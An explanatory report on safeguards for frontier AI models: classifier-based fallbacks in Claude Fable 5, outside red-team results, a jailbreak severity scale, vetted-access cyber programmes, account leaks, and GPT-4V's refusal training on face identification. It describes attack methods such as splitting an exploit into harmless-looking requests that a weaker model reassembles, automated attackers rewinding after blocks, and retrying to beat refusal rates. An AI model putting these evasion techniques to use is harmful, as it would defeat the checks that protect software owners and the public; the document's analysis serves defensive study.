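When a classifier wrongly blocks a picture, the user gets nothing. Anthropic tried to make such mistakes less disruptive in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. If Fable's classifiers flag a request on a risky subject, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. This handover is called a fallback.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, and differs only in its safeguards. Its new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to copy Fable through distillation.

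### The path of a flagged request

In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic describes how the safeguards handle requests about hacking. In an app such as the Claude website, there are four steps:

1. A probe screens every conversation. It reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and looks for patterns typical of hacking.
2. If the probe flags a conversation, a second classifier examines it. This is a separate language model that Anthropic trained for the job. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block Fable.
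3. If they block Fable, Opus 4.8 answers the request.
4. The app tells the user which model answered.

Using two stages saves computing power because the probe uses numbers that Fable has to compute anyway, and the second classifier, which takes more computing power, runs only on what the probe flags. But the second classifier can't catch harmful requests that the probe misses. If the probe catches 99% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 98% of those (invented figures), the pair catches about 97%. The probe therefore has to be very sensitive, and the second classifier can clear many of the probe's false alarms.

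Reading activations may also make a request harder to disguise. Someone can get past a simple word filter by writing in code, but Fable has to work out what the request means before it can help, and the probe may detect that meaning.

Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden conversations. It then added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most and attacks generated by its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

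The classifiers also check what Fable produces, so they can block it in the middle of a task. On ExploitBench, the test of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Fable can therefore do some preliminary work before the handover, though that work may be of little use to an attacker. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tests when the classifiers blocked it and no other model took over.

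Companies that build their own software on Fable get a different default. When a classifier flags a request sent through Anthropic's main API, the system blocks it and returns the reason. The developer can set up an automatic fallback in advance or send the blocked request to another model. Otherwise, the product will fail to answer that request.

A fallback also doesn't guarantee an answer, since Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. Anthropic kept its older, narrower classifiers for biological and chemical weapons, which block a request outright.

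Telling users about the fallback lets them judge the answer knowing that it came from a weaker model, and lets someone with a harmless request try rephrasing it. But it tells attackers that they have been caught, so they can try something else. Anthropic partly makes up for this by keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days, which helps it find attacks spread over many requests.

### The hidden limit on AI development

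Anthropic at first enforced the limit on building advanced AI models without telling users. Instead of sending these requests to a weaker model, it made Fable less effective at the tasks by changing the prompt, altering the model's activations as it worked, or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic estimated that the affected traffic would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The targets were narrow and included AI chip design and systems for training a model across many computers. But a hidden limit does more damage than a visible one when the classifier flags a harmless request. An engineer who sent such a request would have received a worse answer with no way of knowing that the model could do better.

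Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the hidden limit was a serious mistake. After a backlash, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback on 11 June, two days after the launch.

### How the safety margin works

Fable's classifiers deliberately block a band of requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin makes accidental misses less likely and gives some protection against jailbreaks.

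In an invented example, a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous requests score at least 80, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 20 points. If blocking starts at 80, the jailbreak lets through dangerous requests that would normally score between 80 and 99. If blocking starts at 60, dangerous requests still score at least 60 after the jailbreak, so the classifier blocks them. The jailbreak then works only on requests that normally score between 60 and 79, which are probably harmless. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 40 points would still let dangerous requests through.

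Anthropic uses this idea to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak reaches only requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific harmful thing.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

The cost of a wide margin falls on people with harmless requests. The following example assumes a million sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a system that catches all 1,000:

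| Share of sessions that fall back | Fallbacks | Malicious | Harmless | Harmless share of fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 49,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The 5% comes from Anthropic's report that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, so the first row is an upper limit. The number of malicious sessions and the perfect catch rate are assumptions.

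"Harmless" here means that the user had no bad intentions. The 49,000 sessions are not all classifier mistakes, because Anthropic deliberately withholds help with some legitimate work from the public. For example, a professional may want an exploit only to test a client's system, but the classifier is still supposed to flag the request.

In the first row, the system inconveniences 49 well-meaning users for each malicious one it stops. This is worthwhile if stopping a malicious session prevents, on average, more than 49 times as much harm as an unnecessary fallback causes. An answer from Opus inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, so a wide margin is easier to justify with a fallback than with a refusal.

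Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes an Anthropic representative who expected some harmless requests to be blocked at first because of this margin. It also notes that users had already complained about excessive blocking by the company's filters.

Mowshowitz defended the trade-off, arguing that Anthropic would not have released Fable to the public without these safeguards, so users would have gotten Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good argument for someone who rarely triggers the classifiers, but it is much weaker for a security engineer or virologist, whose most important requests may nearly all go to Opus.

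### The suspension in June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Soon afterwards, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable with a prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company denied that this was a real jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon reported that they had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report and responded on 12 June by imposing export controls on both models.

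The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after almost three weeks.

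Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had produced routine defensive work.

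The result for Opus 4.8 is especially relevant because Opus was the fallback model. The bypass defeated the classifier, but the user could have gotten the same information from Opus if Fable had handed over the requests as intended.

However, the comparison covers only what Fable produced for Amazon's researchers, so it doesn't show what the technique could have achieved against harder targets. The comparison also comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale. The government evidently considered the report serious enough to act on, at least at first. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

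Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said answers in the remaining cases might contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. So by Anthropic's account, the public lost some useful help to close a gap that had exposed nothing dangerous. The company may still have had good reason to close it, since the government had just shown it was willing to stop sales over a bypass of this kind.

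### Tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards

Before the launch, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to break the cyber safeguards. Most of them used tasks such as exploiting a flaw, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so that a failed attempt would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill.

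The outside testers included the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body, and Gray Swan, a security company that runs prize contests for attacking AI models. Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE are companies that test AI safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions within hours. It later allowed some attacks of several steps, but not reliable completion of long tasks |
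| Gray Swan, public contest | About 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks for two of the simpler tasks |
| Gray Swan, private contest | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five trying another | A working exploit for Firefox and success on several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |
| ALICE | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed tasks |

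Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the launch, but the UK institute had made progress towards one and was still testing. It warned that its short test was not a fair way to compare Fable with other models.

The contest results look stronger than they are. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 public attempts took about 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick tries. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The public contest and most of the three testing companies' work also used Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's. The probes differed because Anthropic has to train one for each model.

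Anthropic's automated attacker did not have the same limitations. It was a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards, and it could send Fable 5 up to 400 messages per task and rewind whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, each with its normal safeguards. This is probably the best evidence that the new classifiers made a large difference, because the same attacker was used on all three models. However, the tasks were short and mostly simple, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

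Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single questions about hacking, and none worked. The UK institute got answers to such questions within hours, so Fable 5 seems to resist known jailbreaks much better than new ones designed by experts.

Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and most of these results are consistent with that. It aimed to make jailbreaks require enough time and resources that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale.

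### Harmless-looking parts and a second model

In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with updated classifiers. Its system card reports that the classifiers flagged every harmful example in a recall test, and that Fable 5.1 resisted a revised version of the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. Anthropic also published the results of three outside tests.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task required an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. The testers never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic read the transcripts and sorted them as follows:

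| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Fable found and repaired the flaw, which Anthropic allows | 1 |
| Fable helped with harmless-looking parts, but no exploit worked | 6 |
| Fable helped with harmless-looking parts, and a weaker model helped turn them into a working exploit | 4 |

In the last two rows, the testers split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, without showing Fable the target or telling it the overall goal. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal.

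In three of the four successful sessions, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material Fable supplied. In the fourth, Fable wrote several parts and ran the script that combined them, but the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. Each success took a lot of manual work and applied to only one task.

These successes show that any classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss a harmful request split into parts that are each acceptable by themselves. A stricter classifier could refuse the parts, but it would also refuse many programmers who want the same help for ordinary reasons. Keeping records for 30 days gives Anthropic a chance to connect the parts afterwards, though an attacker could spread them over several accounts.

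The importance of the successes depends on what Fable contributed. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results by themselves, which is plausible for well-documented flaws such as Log4Shell, the target in the fourth session. Giving the same testers the same amount of time with only the weaker model would test this prediction.

10a Labs sent more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts to Fable 5.1 and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on many jailbreaking strategies, including techniques from its contests. It ran two tests:

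- In 24 scenarios, Fable received a file of code with a known flaw. The attacker got it to identify flaws and sometimes to write an input demonstrating one, both of which Anthropic allows. It never got a working exploit.
- In a test of 200 questions, half harmful and half dual-use, the attacker got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

A score of zero out of 100 is encouraging, but the true success rate on similar harmful questions could still be about 3%, by the same calculation as for OpenAI's voice check.

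Because Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws, some results that would have counted as jailbreaks of Fable 5 no longer do.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's report showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

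Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on four axes and adding up the scores:

| Axis | What it measures | Example of a low score | Example of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | A scanner already finds the same flaw | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
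| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A trusted researcher found it after months and kept it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using AI models. For example, a jailbreak could produce expert-level attacks but work only for someone very good at prompting.

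A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. The technique in the Amazon report would probably be rated CJS-0 because, according to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything it got Fable to do.

For other jailbreaks, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise the level if the jailbreak had uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer could not block it quickly, or if it became more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks. Without this rule, the scale could underrate a technique that gives experts important new help but scores nothing for breadth or discoverability because it works on only one flaw and remains secret.

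Capability gain may be the hardest part to agree on, because it depends on which existing tools the reviewers choose for comparison. A developer has an interest in choosing strong tools, which make its model's contribution look smaller. An outside reviewer would reduce that problem.

By September, Anthropic was using the four axes in its own reports. It said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. That statement leaves open whether anyone had found a jailbreak at the high level.

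### Why the choice of fallback model matters

A fallback limits the help a user can get on a risky subject to roughly what the weaker model can provide. Axios reported at the launch of Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it would receive. Anthropic's tests give a more mixed picture. The figures for Mythos 5 show what Fable's weights can do without the cyber safeguards:

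| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% of tasks | 78.1% of tasks |
| Finding a flaw in updated open-source software | 80.0% of targets | 61.5% of targets |
| Progress towards a full exploit in Chrome's V8 engine | 78% of steps | 40% of steps |
| Writing a working exploit for Firefox, with some protections removed | 88.4% of attempts | 8.8% of attempts |

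The fallback therefore withholds a great deal of Fable's skill at writing exploits but much less of its skill at reproducing known flaws. It doesn't stop anyone from misusing Opus 4.8, which Anthropic already sold to the public. An attacker who gets Opus 4.8 through a fallback gains nothing over one who chooses it from the start.

This protection would weaken if Anthropic automatically replaced the fallback model with a better one. The original system card said flagged requests in the apps would go to the most recent Opus model. Anthropic then released Opus 5, whose system card placed its hacking skills between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 wrote a working exploit in 52.4% of attempts, about six times the rate for Opus 4.8.

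Fable 5.1 still sends risky hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Opus 5 does too, using a similar probe and second classifier that it triggers less often than Fable 5 does. For biology requests, however, Anthropic had moved the fallback to Opus 5 by August.

A developer using this design has to choose a fallback model for each subject, and may have to keep an old model running after better ones have replaced it elsewhere. The fallback has to be safe enough to answer risky requests but still good enough to be useful. If the developer's weakest useful model is already dangerous in some subject, the developer would have to refuse risky requests on that subject instead.

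Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November that the newest pair again shares one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version. If Anthropic keeps Opus 4.8 as the fallback for hacking requests while Fable improves, well-meaning users flagged by mistake will face a growing drop in quality. A stronger fallback would reduce that drop but give attackers more help without a jailbreak.

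## Opening restricted capabilities to verified users

A classifier can't determine from a request for an exploit whether the sender has permission to attack the target, so Claude Fable 5 blocks professional testers along with criminals. Trusted access gives verified people or organisations a capability that the public version withholds. Two people can therefore send the same request and get different answers if only one has an approved account.

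Verifying users lets the developer check facts that a request doesn't contain, such as the sender's employer and professional qualifications. But an approval covers everything the person asks for within its limits, possibly for months. Approving the wrong applicant may therefore let through thousands of requests, rather than the one that a classifier's mistake lets through.

### From Project Glasswing to a general programme

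Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project aimed to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to strengthen their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). It began with 12 named partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for the model.

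According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations to the project in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software many people depend on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion brought membership to about 200, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

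Anthropic already had a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, that security professionals could apply to join. It relaxed the cyber safeguards on Claude's Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from 6 October applicants could choose between three tiers, all of which included Mythos 5.1 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing members move to the top tier without reapplying.

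Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page, gave these rules in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Breaking into systems to test them, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
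| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The tiers offer the same models with different safeguards. For example, Red Team Access covers requests to build a new attack tool, but Defense Access does not. No tier allows extortion, physical damage, or any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. Approval does not change the biology safeguards.

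### What applicants must prove

Individuals must show a physical, government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number.

These checks establish who the applicant is, but not whether they test systems lawfully, so Red Team Access requires evidence of past work. An established testing firm can point to an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered as a business for at least a year, have two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation provides information that a classifier can't detect, though Anthropic mostly has to take the company's word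 for it.

Members normally have to let Anthropic keep records of their use to look for abuse. These records matter more here than for ordinary accounts because the classifiers block less. Some organisations that already have an exemption for Mythos or Fable can join without data retention. This protects their confidential code but leaves Anthropic without the evidence it would need to investigate misuse by one of them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

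Other rules make accounts harder to steal. Companies often connect their software to a model with an API key, a long password that the software sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the account. Members with Defense Access must replace their keys at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment works for about three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier. It will also require a login method that resists phishing, such as a physical device that works only on the real website.

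Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds malware protection and a single company-wide login system. Anthropic gives conflicting instructions for these two tiers, telling applicants in one part of the page to replace API keys every seven days and in another to turn the keys off. Applicants attest that they have these protections, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

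### Rejections and the US government's role

In an October version of the page, Anthropic said it may turn down an organisation if its main business isn't defensive or if Anthropic can't confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities to another use, and whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

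Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. An applicant that runs a power grid must also show that it is authorised to test such systems and describe work that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Government officials may know about threats that a company can't see, but their involvement gives one country influence over who can use the model to test infrastructure elsewhere. Anthropic's public rules do not specify whether the government can veto an application.

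### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI runs a similar programme but also trains special models for it. In June 2026, it offered ordinary GPT-5.5, a version with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that the company split its Daybreak programme into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, while Daybreak Red covers advanced testing and includes a more specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

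OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a small group of Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, explains that OpenAI trains its Cyber models both to be better at security work and to refuse fewer dual-use requests. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. A thief would therefore gain more from stealing a GPT-6 Cyber account than from stealing one that gave access to an older public model with some refusals removed.

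At the end of November, OpenAI gave different users the following access:

| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
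| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for the Blue tier. OpenAI had promised to loosen the limits on Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, by admitting more defenders through that tier. In November it said it was extending an early test of Astra to more organisations and researchers. But under the general rules, a researcher with only Blue approval still got the same version of Astra as everyone else.

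After approval, the safeguards relax only if an administrator has enabled Daybreak for particular employees or projects and it is on for the request being made. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from an approved list of network addresses, so a stolen key would be of little use from any other address.

Google has a comparable scheme called Fairwind, which Shao reports gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber restrictions.

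OpenAI has applied the same idea to the life sciences. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program, which offered vetted customers a less restricted model for work such as biodefence. OpenAI said it would consider an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the planned research. Checking these controls is sensible because an honest scientist can still cause harm if a dangerous germ escapes.

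### Products that hide the model

A developer can also let people benefit from a restricted model without letting them prompt it. In August 2026, Anthropic began running Claude Security, its tool for checking software, on Mythos 5. A customer selects code, and Mythos searches it and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair. The customer can't ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an exploit. Anyone who wants help with a repair has to use a model they already have access to, and a person must approve each change.

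A list of flaws can still help an attacker, who could submit open-source code that other companies run. The extra risk is probably small because any user can already ask Fable 5.1 to search source code. An attacker could also hide a prompt injection in the code. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its intended task.

Security companies that want to serve customers with a restricted Claude model need a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic distinguishes three types:

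- In a managed service, the company's own staff use the model, and the customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, the customer uses software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output.
- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as a chatbot that passes the customer's questions to the model.

Suppose a hospital wants its software checked. A consultant who runs Mythos and delivers a report is providing a managed service. A scanner that the hospital starts by pressing a button is a constrained product, but if the hospital can also type questions to the model, the scanner is an unconstrained product.

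In October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. By early December it also accepted constrained products, but only for Defense Access and only with data retention. It did not yet allow unconstrained products, whose users could prompt the model without going through the programme's checks themselves. OpenAI bars Daybreak members from using their access to serve customers, and refers companies that want to do this to a separate partner programme.

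### Leaks, stolen accounts and mistaken approvals

Outsiders got into Project Glasswing on the day it began. According to The Next Web, members of a private Discord group that collects information about unreleased AI models reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Two weeks later, the group was still using the model, though apparently not for attacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

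Preventing this would have required tighter control of the contractor's staff and systems. Better vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have stopped the group, because it never applied.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that each person independently has a one in 1,000 chance per year (an invented figure) of leaking access or losing control of their account. Among 3,000 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Among 25 people, the limit for Specialized Access, it is about 2.5%. The cap lowers the risk at each organisation, but the risk across the whole programme still grows as more organisations join, reaching about 92% with 100 organisations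 of 25 users each.

The Discord case shows that someone could gain access to the model, but it isn't evidence for Lindner's further conclusion that China must already have obtained it.

Criminals already steal ordinary AI accounts. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes investigations by Google's security teams in which thieves sometimes ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings by the security company Bitsight that stolen keys also power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

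A strong login check doesn't prevent every theft of this kind. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes malware that copies session tokens, the pieces of data that keep a user logged in. A thief with a valid token can skip the login. This is a good reason for Anthropic's rules on company devices and malware protection, but those rules don't apply to Defense Access, the tier most people will use.

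Both companies prohibit resale. Anthropic can remove a member that serves customers without permission, and it limits the upper tiers to people on the team named in the application. These rules should deter a security firm that depends on its access. They do less to stop an employee from quietly passing on the model's answers, because the requests would come from an approved person on an approved device.

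As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of anyone stealing, sharing or reselling an account in the Cyber Verification Program or Daybreak, or of either company approving an attacker by mistake. This is only weak evidence that the checks work, because Anthropic's three tiers were two months old and a careful attacker could escape notice.

Reviewers can also wrongly reject applicants. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page for the earlier version of the programme, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants. Neither company has published error rates for its vetting, so outsiders can't compare its accuracy with that of the classifiers it partly replaces.

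### Who gets left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Organisations had lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview for two months before Fable 5 came out in June. A security company that gets access can find flaws its competitors miss. Large companies probably have better contacts at Anthropic and more staff to handle an application.

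This objection is partly answered now that an independent researcher with a paid Claude plan can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos, and expect a decision in about two days. But someone who tests systems alone can't get Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however good their record. The companies have some reason for caution, since a lone tester has no employer to run background checks or control their devices, but the restriction still excludes people who do the same work as the approved firms.

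Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply as individuals, but many lack the time or money to use a powerful model well. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source projects find and repair flaws. The fund began with a few large grants, so most maintainers will benefit only if one of those organisations helps them. The credits pay for use of the model but not for maintainers' time.

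In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which regularly scans open-source projects for free using its strongest models. Maintainers don't need direct access to a restricted model, but they have to check its findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of those 19 may have described ordinary bugs worth fixing, but a volunteer still has to read all 34 reports to find the 15 that matter most.

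Defenders outside the United States have had less reliable access. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that it included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days after the expansion, the US export controls cut off foreign users of the newer Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, only some vetted US organisations could use its successor, Mythos 5.1, before October.

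The October expansion opened applications more widely, and Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible in other countries. But Anthropic may still reject a trustworthy hospital because the local government could seize its access. Better identity checks can't remove that risk. A constrained product might serve such a hospital better, because a government that took over the account could request scans but could not have the model write an attack.

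## Training a model not to identify people

A developer can keep a chatbot off the web by not connecting a browser, but can't disconnect face recognition from a model that reads pictures. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, learned what film stars, dogs and menus look like from the same internet text and pictures. OpenAI left its knowledge of faces in the weights and trained the model to refuse when a user asked who someone was.

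### GPT-4V's long preview

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 but did not make image input generally available until September 2023. From March 2023, it gave early access to selected users, including Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind and partially sighted people. More than a thousand other testers used the model over three months. OpenAI studied samples of their requests from July and August, partly to learn how often people would ask the model to identify someone.

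GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, which relays a New York Times report. Specialised services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes could identify far more people. GPT-4 could also make mistakes, such as correctly recognising that someone ran a company but giving the wrong name.

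The preview kept most people from using image input at all, even to read a menu. The refusals in the released model covered only certain questions about people:

- who someone is, or whether two photographs show the same person;
- sensitive traits, such as age or race;
- conclusions that a picture can't support, such as what job a woman has.

### How refusal training works

To train a model to refuse certain requests, a developer collects examples of them and pairs each with the answer the developer wants. Further training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. If the examples are varied enough, the model also declines similar requests that were not in the training data.

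OpenAI described how it trained its model to refuse requests for unsupported conclusions about people. It started with prompts that testers had written to provoke bad answers, and human reviewers checked them before training. One example combined a photograph with a question about the person's personality type, and the desired answer was a one-sentence apology and refusal. After training, the model declined every request of this kind in OpenAI's internal test, though only half of its refusals were as short as OpenAI wanted. OpenAI did not describe its training examples for questions about identity, but it probably used a similar method.

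Because the model still knows the face, a jailbreak or fine-tuning may bring out the name.

### Refusal rate and accuracy

OpenAI tested identification with photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, who stood in for private and semi-private people. In one task, the model had to name a prominent person from a single picture. In the other, it received a reference photograph and had to find the same person among other pictures, which it could do without having learned the face in training.

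GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, and its accuracy was 0%. Both measures are needed because the refusal rate doesn't show whether the remaining answers were right, and low accuracy can result from either refusals or wrong names. A wrong name could lead a user to accuse or harass the wrong person. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so a model that always guessed would have been right about 20% of the time. The 0% score therefore suggests that the model was declining to choose.

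A 98% refusal rate gives less protection when a user can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in 35 attempts would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%.

But the attempts are probably not independent, because a model tends to treat the same photograph and question the same way each time. In the extreme case, it would always answer for 2% of photographs and never for the rest, so 35 attempts with one photograph would still have only a 2% chance of success. However, a user can learn from each refusal and change the request, so later attempts may have a better chance than the first.

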